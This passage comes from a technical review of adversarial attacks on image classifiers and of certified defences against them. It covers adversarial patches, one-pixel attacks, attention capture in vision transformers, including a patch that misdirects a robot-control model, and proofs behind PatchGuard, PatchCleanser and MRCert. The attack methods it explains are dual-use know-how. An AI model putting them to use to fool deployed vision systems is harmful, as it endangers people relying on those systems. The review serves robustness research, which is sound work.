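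They then optimised noise over 100 photos and random positions, as Brown and colleagues had done, and kept it within the normal pixel range. On 100 new photos, with the noise in the bottom right corner, the network predicted the target class 74% of the time. Success depended heavily on the target. "Baseball" was easy to force and "volcano" was hard, perhaps because a baseball is recognisable from a small piece of texture. The noise didn't have to work at other sizes or angles, which probably helps explain why it could be smaller than the toaster patch.

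Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, took the limit on area to its extreme:

$$\max_{e}\; f_{adv}(x + e) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|e\|_0 \le d$$

Here $f_{adv}$ is the probability of the wrong class, and $\|e\|_0$ counts the pixels altered by the change $e$, which can be at most $d$. Unlike the usual limits on pixel distance, this one doesn't restrict how much each pixel changes, so when $d = 1$ the attack can change a single pixel by any amount. The attack searches for that pixel by trial and selection, which requires the network's output probabilities but not its weights.

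Changing one pixel made three networks mislabel between 23% and 35% of CIFAR-10 test images, and made AlexNet, an older network, mislabel 16% of ImageNet images. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1/51,529 of the ImageNet images tested. The attack made the three CIFAR-10 networks mislabel 64% to 73% of a variant test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged copies, but it was also less restricted on that set. Unlike the toaster patch, each pixel change is specific to one image.

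It is still unknown whether transformers resist single-pixel changes. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies, none of which tested whether cutting an image into patches, as transformers do, gives any protection.

Measured robustness to few-pixel noise also depends on the strength of the attacks used. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the current standard test runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On networks trained to resist such noise, one attack left 75% to 84% of images unbroken, but a random search left only 35% to 61%. Testing with the weaker attack alone would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

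### Why a few cells can outvote the rest

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photos with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. The network misclassified 99.9% of the photos.

A small adversarial patch can influence distant cells of ResNet-50's feature map because every cell can depend on every pixel. Xiang and colleagues ran the last layer on each cell separately to give each one its own label. The patch raised the share of wrongly labelled cells from 59.9% to 84.4%, and from 15.3% to 56.4% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Some cells were still labelled correctly because a cell responds mainly to the centre of its receptive field.

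Second, there is no upper limit on the points a cell can give to a class, because the ReLU removes negative values but doesn't cap large ones. Global average pooling then passes an extreme value directly into the class score.

Suppose that 45 of the 49 cells are clean and give the true class 2 points each. The other four are corrupted and each give a wrong class $v$ points. The true class scores $90/49 \approx 1.84$ and the wrong class scores $4v/49$, so the patch wins once $v$ exceeds 22.5. The umbrella in the occlusion example gave 6 points per cell, and four such cells would lose easily here. The required strength falls quickly as the patch reaches more cells:

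| Corrupted cells | Total for the true class | Points each corrupted cell must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 66 | 4.1 |

Real patches exploit both properties. They corrupt cells well beyond the squares they cover, and Xiang and colleagues, who plotted only values above 20 points, found that patches tend to produce extremely large evidence for the wrong class. If every cell had an equal vote, 45 clean cells would outvote four corrupted ones whatever the value of $v$. Defences that clip or mask extreme cells are based on this idea.

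Brown and colleagues instead attributed their result to salience. ImageNet gives one label to photos that may show several things, so a network has to learn to pick the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubted this. They took photos that a network misclassified because of their noise and adjusted pixels across the whole image until the original label returned. Often at least as much of the adjustment fell outside the noise as inside it, and in some photos little of it fell inside the noisy square.

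This is consistent with the account based on cells. The adjustments show which pixels most easily restore the right answer, and strengthening the outline of a whale may do that even if the wrong evidence comes from the patch.

### Capturing attention

The averaging weights in a convolutional network are fixed at 1/49 per cell. In a transformer, the patch can change the weights themselves.

Researchers call the vector that a transformer makes from each 16 by 16 square of the image a token. In every layer, each token produces a query $q$ and a key $k$. The share of attention that token $j$ pays to token $i$ is

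$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{\,b_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{\,b_{jm}}}, \qquad b_{ji} = \frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $b_{ji}$ is the match score. The exponential that lets a transformer nearly ignore blank squares works just as strongly in favour of a token with a very high score.

If attention replaces plain averaging in the 49-cell example, a single corrupted cell whose match score is 6.1 points above the others gets about 90% of the weight. The 48 clean cells share the remaining 10%, which gives the true class 0.2 points. The wrong class then wins if $v > 0.22$, compared with $v > 96$ under plain averaging. Real transformers repeat this step over many heads and layers, so the numbers are only illustrative.

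Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how one key can match nearly every query at once. The queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a single key towards the queries makes it the best match for most of them. Training makes this easier by increasing the weights in the matrices that turn tokens into queries and keys. In the first layer of the transformer ViT-B, the largest factor by which the product of these matrices can stretch a vector rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

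Ordinary gradient attacks mostly miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the tokens' content, so an attack that follows the gradient is optimised almost as if the weights were fixed. Their attack also optimises the patch directly to raise its match scores. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photos with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, exactly covering one token.

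| Network (image width) | Unmodified | Ordinary attack | Attack that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (224) | 80.6% | 49.0% | does not apply |
| ViT-B (224) | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B (384) | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B (224) | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B (384) | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The patch covers 0.5% of the smaller images and 0.17% of the larger ones. Targeting attention made the attack stronger on all four transformers, but the ordinary attack had already caused most of the drop in accuracy, so the patch's capture of attention doesn't fully explain their vulnerability. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the corner position also favours ResNet-50, because a patch in the centre could harm a convolutional network more.

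A patch can also capture only part of a model's attention. *DRIFT* (2026) measured this in π0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The patch region covered 3.5% of the image tokens. On clean images, this region received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl". With the patch in place, it received 28% to 33%, and the robot closed its gripper without approaching the bowl.

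Some newer object-detection transformers use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few positions. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that one token can no longer draw attention from every query in such a model, though later attacks use a second patch to steer which positions nearby queries attend to.

### Dense noise and faint noise

Transformers coped with missing squares far better than ResNet-50 in the previous section, but they can do worse against adversarial patches. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens in *Patch-Fool*. They attacked the squares that mattered most to each network in 2,500 ImageNet photos, varying how many pixels they changed and by how much.

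| Noise | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, each pixel changed by at most 8 steps of 255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One square, no limit on strength | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| About 25 pixels, all in one square | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 250 pixels, all in one square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| About 250 pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |

DeiT-S, which turns each square of the image into a token, was more robust than ResNet-50 when the changes within a square were few or faint. It was much less robust when strong noise filled a single square, because such noise can turn that token into almost anything, including one that draws most of the attention. When 250 altered pixels were spread over the image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to zero. DeiT-S was more robust to this, since only one or two pixels changed in each square and each token therefore changed much less. Fully altering four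 squares, about 2% of the image, reduced both networks' accuracy to about 1% or less.

### Size, angle and position

Size is the main limit on a patch's effectiveness in practice. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised patches for 100 target classes against a ResNet-50 and tested each on 512 photos. They varied size, angle and position separately, and compared the conditions each patch was optimised for with those it was tested under.

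Attack success dropped sharply once a patch was narrower than about 30% of the image's width, or 67 pixels in a 224-pixel image. A patch of that width covers 9% of the image's area, close to the 10% that Karmon and colleagues gave for the toaster patch. Patches optimised at large sizes kept more of their effect when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues suggest that a large patch depends less on individual pixels, so its pattern survives at lower resolution.

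A patch optimised over a wide range of rotation angles worked at more angles but was less effective at its best angle than a patch optimised for a narrow range. Position mattered least, as placing the patch over the region that most influenced the network gave a slight but not statistically significant gain over random placement.

These results apply to patches that must work on unknown photos. An attacker who knows the photo can use a much smaller patch, as in the tests with 16-pixel squares, and can do more damage by choosing where to put it. In Fu and colleagues' test, attacking the most influential square instead of a random one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%, but DeiT-S's only from 7.4% to 6.3%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) maps the effect of position in more detail by pasting ten ready-made patches at 12,544 positions on each ImageNet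 validation photo, at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, and recording how a ResNet-50 responds.

### From one model to another

An attacker often can't see the weights of the network they are attacking and has to rely on a patch made for a different model. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, tested how well such patches work across models. They made ten patches, each for a different target class and each 50 pixels wide, which is about 5% of the image. They optimised the patches against three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), pasted each onto 5,000 photos with random shifts and rotations, and tested 127 models on the patched photos.

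On the three networks used for optimisation, accuracy fell by 41 to 49 points, and 26% to 61% of photos received the target label. On GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception v3, which were not used for optimisation, accuracy still fell by 20 to 28 points, but only 2% to 11% of photos received the target label. The patches therefore transferred much better at lowering accuracy than at producing the target label. Some of the lost accuracy is due to occlusion, since a 50-pixel square can hide part of the object. Fendley and colleagues' threshold suggests that patches this small would be fairly weak even on the network they were made for.

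Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran the same ten patches on ten classifiers, including two transformers.

| Network | Unmodified | With patch | Patch and impulse noise | Target label, patch only | Target label, patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
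| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, lowers accuracy even without a patch, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that noise and patch reinforce each other. The target labels are better evidence that they do. There is no reason to expect random noise to push photos towards "banana" or "typewriter keyboard", yet these labels became about three to thirteen times as common when the researchers added noise.

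ViT-B/16 lost only 2.4 points to these patches, but Lovisotto and colleagues reduced a network of the same type to 0.1% accuracy with an adaptive attack, in which the patch is optimised for the exact model under attack. Their patch covered a tenth of the image. A model's resistance to patches made for other networks is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

An adversarial patch made for one model can have almost no effect on others. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested convolutional and transformer models that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch made for one of them lowered that model's score from 0.90 to 0.79 but barely changed the others' scores.

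Related backbones share more weaknesses, and CLIP and its successors are widely used as ready-made backbones. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), patches for infrared images made to attack OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on that model, and 31% to 51% on average across the CLIP-family models attacked. Patches made for Meta's version averaged only 13% to 28%.

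Newer pretraining hasn't removed the problem either. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four transformers to tell photos of people from other photos and made a patch for each. With the patches, DINO, the 2021 forerunner of DINOv2, missed the person in 99.97% of cases and DINOv3 in 65%. An older transformer pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, missed the person in 40% of cases. An otherwise similar one pretrained on the 1,000-class set did so in 66%. Cools and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data helps, but four models are a small sample for that conclusion.

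The patches in that study were also large, covering 30% to 60% of the image. A plain grey square that size would hide many of the people too, so the figures combine the effects of the pattern and of occlusion.

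## Certified limits on what a patch can do

Many early patch defences stopped known patches but failed against adaptive attacks. A certified defence provides a proof that no patch of a stated size can change the label of a given image, whatever the patch's pixels and position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof, so accuracy on the test set can't fall below it under any patch of that size.

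### Limiting the cells a patch can reach

In the 49-cell example, four corrupted cells could outweigh 45 clean ones because there was no limit on the points each cell could contribute. A defence can limit how many cells the patch reaches, how much each cell contributes, or both.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. Because a 1 by 1 filter doesn't cover neighbouring positions, the receptive field stays small, such as 17 or 33 pixels wide instead of 483. The network scores each small region separately and ignores how the regions are arranged. With 33-pixel regions, the correct label was among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photos.

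For a patch $p$ pixels wide, a receptive field of $r$ pixels and cells $s$ pixels apart, the patch can reach a square of cells at most $w$ cells wide:

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image. In the BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields, whose cells are 8 pixels apart, the patch can affect at most 6 by 6 cells out of 26 by 26, or about 5% of them. In ResNet-50, the formula gives a width of 17 cells, but the whole map is only 7 cells wide, so the patch can affect every cell.

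Even with a small receptive field, one corrupted cell can decide the prediction if its score is extreme. Suppose the classifier in the 49-cell example therefore clips each cell's contribution to between 0 and 10 points. Four corrupted cells can then add at most 40 points against 90, so the patch fails whatever its pixels are.

Clipping alone isn't enough either. Nine corrupted cells can add 90 points, more than the 80 from the remaining clean cells, and in ResNet-50 a patch can affect all 49 cells. Local evidence protects a classifier only if the rule that combines it also limits how much a few cells can change the score. Many part-matching models keep only the best match in the image, so one corrupted cell can set the score.

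With clipping, the certificate is a simple comparison. Let $\delta$ be the true class's lead over its closest rival among the clean cells, $k$ the number of cells the patch can reach, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ the clipping limits. The label is safe if

$$\delta > k\,(c_{\max} - c_{\min}).$$

In the example, 90 is greater than 4 × 10. Clipped BagNet, an early defence of this kind, maps each cell's score to between −1 and 1, so the lead must exceed $2k$.

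### Removing the most suspicious window

In tests by Xiang and colleagues on ImageNette, clipping each cell's score at 5 points lowered the 17-pixel BagNet's accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9%, but ResNet-50's only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Each BagNet cell covers a small region, so few cells recognise the object, and clipping lowers the high scores those few need to outweigh the rest.

The PatchGuard defence removes suspicious cells. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the $w$ by $w$ window of cells with the highest total score, and deletes it. It then predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

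The proof bounds what a wrong class can gain. Suppose it has $t$ points outside the cells the patch reaches, and the patch adds $e$ points inside them. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most points, $e'$. The patch's own window is one of the candidates, so $e' \ge e$, and the wrong class keeps

$$t + e - e' \le t.$$

The patch can't give a wrong class more points than it already gets from the clean cells. The true class can lose the points in the patch's window and those in the window that PatchGuard deletes. If the true class still outscores every wrong class for every possible patch position, the patch can't change the label. In the 49-cell example, with a window of 2 by 2 cells, the wrong class loses its $4v$ points, however large $v$ is, while the true class keeps 41 × 2 = 82.

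Deleting a window lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly, because the remaining cells usually predict the same class. On ImageNette with a patch covering 3% of the image, PatchGuard certified 83.0% of images and Clipped BagNet certified 45.9%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost identical (94.8% and 94.9%).

### Covering the patch without knowing where it is

BagNet's small regions limit its accuracy. On ImageNet, the 17-pixel version labels 56.5% of photos correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this limit by masking the image instead of the feature map, which works with any classifier.

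The defence starts with a set of square masks placed so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch and a 6 by 6 grid of masks, $s$ is 33, so each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the image. The defence then works in two rounds.

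1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and take each copy whose label differs from it. Add every mask in turn to that copy and classify the results. If they all keep the copy's label, return that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a banana as a toaster in 35 of the 36 masked copies. In the remaining copy, the mask covers the patch, so the classifier labels it "banana". The patch stays hidden when any second mask is added, so the label normally stays "banana", and the defence returns it despite the 35 "toaster" labels.

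To certify an image, the procedure takes the clean version and tries every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations. If the classifier gives the right label for all of them, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence fail. The proof covers each way the defence can return a label:

- **All copies agree in the first round.** One mask covers the patch. The copy with this mask is pixel for pixel the same as the masked clean image, so its label is right. The copies can't all agree on a wrong label.
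- **A differing copy passes the second round.** If its label were wrong, adding the mask that covers the patch would produce a clean image with two masks. The classifier labels that image correctly, so the copy would fail the test.
- **The most common label wins by default.** If it were wrong, the copy with the covered patch would differ from it and reach the second round. All its two-mask versions are free of the patch and get the right label, so the defence would already have returned that label.

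The certificate is therefore a test of occlusion. It requires the network to recognise the object behind any two of the masks.

### What the two approaches achieve

The table gives ImageNet results from the PatchCleanser paper. Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified photos with the defence running and set up for a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
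|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The undefended transformer scores 84.8% on clean photos, about one point higher than with PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a 2% patch is higher than PatchGuard's accuracy with no patch at all. However, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per photo with 36 masks, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation by combining the two approaches. It can apply the two rounds of masking to an intermediate feature map, so that only the later layers have to run again for each mask.

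PatchCleanser does badly when one mask can hide everything that distinguishes the classes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma et al., 2026) tested it on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images, although they labelled at least 97.9% of clean signs correctly. A mask near the border caused about 3% errors in the smaller network, while a mask over the centre caused 50% to 59%, because speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. Training the networks on signs covered by pairs of the same masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

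*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published certified accuracies on ImageNet, 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that several of them, usually six, cover any patch. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, the method returns it. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule returns the right label. If the patch leaves the right label on one more masked copy, the count becomes seven and the method returns the most common label, which may be wrong. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that the PatchCleanser paper reports for Minority Reports, a defence that only has to detect a 2% patch, not recover the label. PatchCleanser's own figures are lower but have a complete proof, so they are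 the safer reference.

### Images that may already carry a patch

A test image has a known correct label and no patch, but a camera image in use may have no known label and may contain a patch. A system could replace the correct label with the network's own output and check whether that output stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check always fails on an image whose patch has already fooled the network, because the mask that covers the patch changes the output back to the original label. PatchCleanser may still return the right label for such an image, but it can't certify that label.

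A certificate for the incoming image has to cover every image that differs from it by one patch. The clean image is one of these, so the certificate guarantees that the defence gives both images the same label. But the set also includes images with a second patch elsewhere, so the defence has to withstand two patches.

MRCert applies more masks when an image looks more suspicious. If no pair of masks changes the network's label, it returns that label. Otherwise it looks for one mask after which adding any two more doesn't change the label. Such a mask indicates a single patch, and MRCert returns the label under it. If it finds none, it tries pairs of masks in the same way. The certificate requires the label to survive one more mask than the test does. For an apparently clean image, no three masks may change the label. For an image with one patch, no three masks added to the first may change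 it.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE and with a voting defence that classifies many pieces of the image separately. The last column gives the share of clean ImageNet photos for which the defence is guaranteed to return the right label and a certificate even after an attacker adds a patch.

| Defence and patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified, clean photo | Certified after any patch |
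|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| Voting, 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| Voting, 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Both methods were also tested on 500 photos attacked with real patches. Among the photos on which a 16-pixel patch fooled the network, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. But with 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE labelled 62.2% of all the attacked photos correctly and MRCert only 49.0%. The extra masks add certificates but lose some correct answers.

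### Checking an ordinary network for every patch position

In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a network resists patches without masks or clipping. They compute the largest lead in score that any allowed change could give a chosen wrong class over the true one. If that lead is zero or negative, no allowed change can produce that wrong label.

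They divide the image into small groups of pixels. The attacker may change $k$ groups, each by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x^{(g)} - x_*^{(g)}\|_2 \le \varepsilon\, G_g, \qquad G_g \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_g G_g = k$$

Here $x_*^{(g)}$ holds the original pixels of group $g$, $x^{(g)}$ holds the changed ones, and $G_g$ is 1 if the attacker changes that group. Solving the problem exactly takes too long because each $G_g$ is a yes-or-no choice and each ReLU is either on or off.

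A semidefinite relaxation removes the ReLU choices. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. The last condition contains products, so the method puts all the network's values into one vector and works with the table of their pairwise products. In terms of that table, the condition is linear. The relaxation doesn't require the table to come from a single vector, only that it be positive semidefinite, a property that all such tables have and that solvers handle efficiently. To remove the choice of location, Nakagawa and colleagues replace the separate limits with one shared budget:

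$$\sum_g \|x^{(g)} - x_*^{(g)}\|_2 \le k\varepsilon$$

An attacker may now spread the budget over many groups. Both steps only enlarge the set of allowed changes, so a proof for the larger set also covers the patch.

In tests on very small networks, the shared budget raised the computed maximum by only 0.34% on average and took less than 3% of the time. On one network trained to resist attacks, the method verified 91% of the test images, while three existing methods, designed for faint changes to the whole image, verified at most 70%. On a larger network with ordinary training, it verified 69%, while two of the existing methods verified 84%. The networks classified handwritten digits and had at most three hidden layers of 100 units. The patch was a group of four pixels with a limit on how much they could change, and each proof ruled out only one wrong label, so the method is still far from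 handling a sticker on a photograph.

### What a certificate leaves out

Every mask-based certificate assumes a maximum patch size. If the real patch is larger, the masks may fail to cover it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Overestimating the size is safer. When Xiang and colleagues set PatchCleanser up for a patch with four times the real area, its clean accuracy hardly changed, although its certified accuracy fell gradually. Very large patches lower certified accuracy under any setting. With the vision transformer, it was 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch (8% of the image) and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch (a quarter of the image).

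Certification also depends on the patch's shape, since a long thin strip can extend beyond a square mask of larger area. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, the researchers used masks for six shapes. On 500 ImageNet photos, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone.

PatchCleanser needs two masks to cover two patches, so its first round has to try every pair of masks, and it certifies a photo only if the classifier gives the right label under every set of four masks. In tests on the same number of photos, it certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image and 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%, although the attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence could certify any photo against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger.

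These guarantees don't cover rotation of the whole picture. PatchCleanser's proof requires a single mask that makes the altered image identical to the clean image under the same mask, and PatchGuard's requires the cells outside one window to keep their clean scores. A rotation of even one degree changes pixels across the whole frame, so neither condition holds. A certificate for an upright photo therefore doesn't extend to the same photo tilted, which has to pass the check itself under all 666 mask combinations.

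## Why robustness to one change does not bring robustness to another

A patch certificate covers only the patches it assumes, and robustness from training is almost as narrow. For each training image, adversarial training optimises faint pixel noise against the current network, adds it to the image, and trains the network on the result. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search over rotations and shifts on networks trained this way.

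| Accuracy | MNIST, standard | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| Worst rotation | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Worst shift | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Worst rotation and shift | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy under the combined search by three points but lowered it by twelve points on unmodified photos. On MNIST, the network did far worse with noise training than with ordinary training. Shifts caused the drop, since accuracy under the worst rotation hardly changed.

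Engstrom and colleagues then added noise on top of the rotations and shifts. In their plots, the two attacks together lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, combined noise with rotation and shift on CIFAR-10. Their noise-trained network labelled 84.9% of unmodified photos correctly, 53.0% under noise and 18.5% under the worst rotation and shift. When they added noise to the rotated and shifted photos, accuracy fell to 3.5%. If the two attacks had acted independently, accuracy would have been about 12%. The combined attack lowers it further because it computes the noise for each photo after rotating and shifting it.

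### A defence that fits one kind of noise

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined an MNIST network trained on noise that could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that its defence was specific to that noise. The dominant first-layer filters output zero for any pixel below a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so these filters removed the permitted noise from them.

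An attacker can get past a network's brightness thresholds by changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. Against noise of this kind, a search that didn't use gradients cut the network's accuracy to 14.0%. Accuracy was 78.1% under a gradient search, which fails because a threshold provides no useful gradient to follow. *Generalist++* (2025) also notes that robustness drops sharply when the test noise is of a different type from the training noise. A brightness threshold also doesn't help when a pen stroke has moved three pixels to the left at full brightness.

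### A problem in which the two demands conflict

Better training might find a network that resists both changes, unless the two demands are incompatible. Tramèr and Boneh proved that they nearly are in an artificial classification problem adapted from earlier work. An "image" is a grid of $d+1$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

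Here $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $x_0$ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the others is a weak clue, but there are many of them. With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 200$, $x_0$ has mean $\pm 1$ and a spread of 0.5, and each of the others has mean $\pm 0.14$ and a spread of 1.

The noise attacker may change every number by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.28 here. The rotation attacker may swap $x_0$ into any of $N$ positions on the grid. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 7 \times 7 = 49$. Moving the weak clues around does not help the attacker, because they all follow the same distribution.

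A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is wrong at most 8% of the time under noise, since a change of 0.28 is small compared with 1. But a rotation attacker can swap any of 48 weak clues into that position, and almost always finds one with the wrong sign. A second classifier ignores the 49 positions that can be swapped and adds up the remaining weak clues. Swaps cannot affect it, and it is wrong at most 5% of the time. Under noise, however, a change of 0.28 shifts the average of every weak clue from 0.14 to −0.14, and the sum then points to the wrong class about 96% of the time.

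The theorem covers every possible classifier. Its error rate, averaged over the two attackers, is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where the last term shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when $N$ grows. Guessing gives 1/2. For $N = 49$, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% errors, although each specialist stays below 10% against its own attacker.

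The proof shows that the two attackers can make images of opposite classes look alike.

1. The noise attacker takes an image of class $+1$ and lowers every weak clue by $2\eta$. The weak clues now follow exactly the distribution of class $-1$, while the strong clue still points to $+1$.
2. The rotation attacker takes an image of class $-1$, whose strong clue is near $-1$. Among the $N$ positions there is nearly always a weak clue that happens to be near $+1$, and the attacker swaps it with the strong one. The old strong clue now sits among the weak ones, where a value near $-1$ is unremarkable.
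3. Both attackers have produced an image with a strong clue for $+1$ and weak clues for $-1$. The probabilities of any event under the two resulting distributions differ by at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.
4. A classifier therefore behaves almost identically on both, but the right answer is $+1$ for one and $-1$ for the other. Whatever accuracy it gains against one attacker it loses against the other, so its two accuracies add up to barely more than 1.

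In step 3, Tramèr and Boneh show that swapping $x_0$ with the value at a random position gives nearly the same distribution as drawing an image made only of weak clues, whichever way the strong clue pointed. A second swap can then produce a strong clue that points the other way.

The same problem helps explain why combined attacks are strong. Suppose an attacker can divide the total allowed change between rotation and noise. If the most damaging position for $x_0$ is close by, moving it there uses only a small part of that total. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, this attacker beats one who must choose between full rotation and full noise, provided that all the weights are positive and $x_0$ has the largest. Mixing two types of pixel noise gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because the mixture shifts the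 sum by an average of the two separate shifts.

Rowe and colleagues study a nearly identical problem in which the attacker can use both changes at full strength. They prove that no linear classifier can then do better than guessing, even with unlimited training data, although a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy without an attack. The proof doesn't rule out success by deeper networks.

### Random rotations

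An attacker who picks the worst angle is a severe test. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, asked whether the conflict remains when the angle is random. In their artificial problem the strong clue agrees with the label with probability $p$ and sits at the centre of the image, where rotation doesn't move it. Rotation cycles the weak clues, whose signs follow a fixed pattern. The best classifier for upright images is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% on rotated ones. The trade-off for any classifier is

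$$\text{accuracy under noise} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\times \text{accuracy under random rotation}.$$

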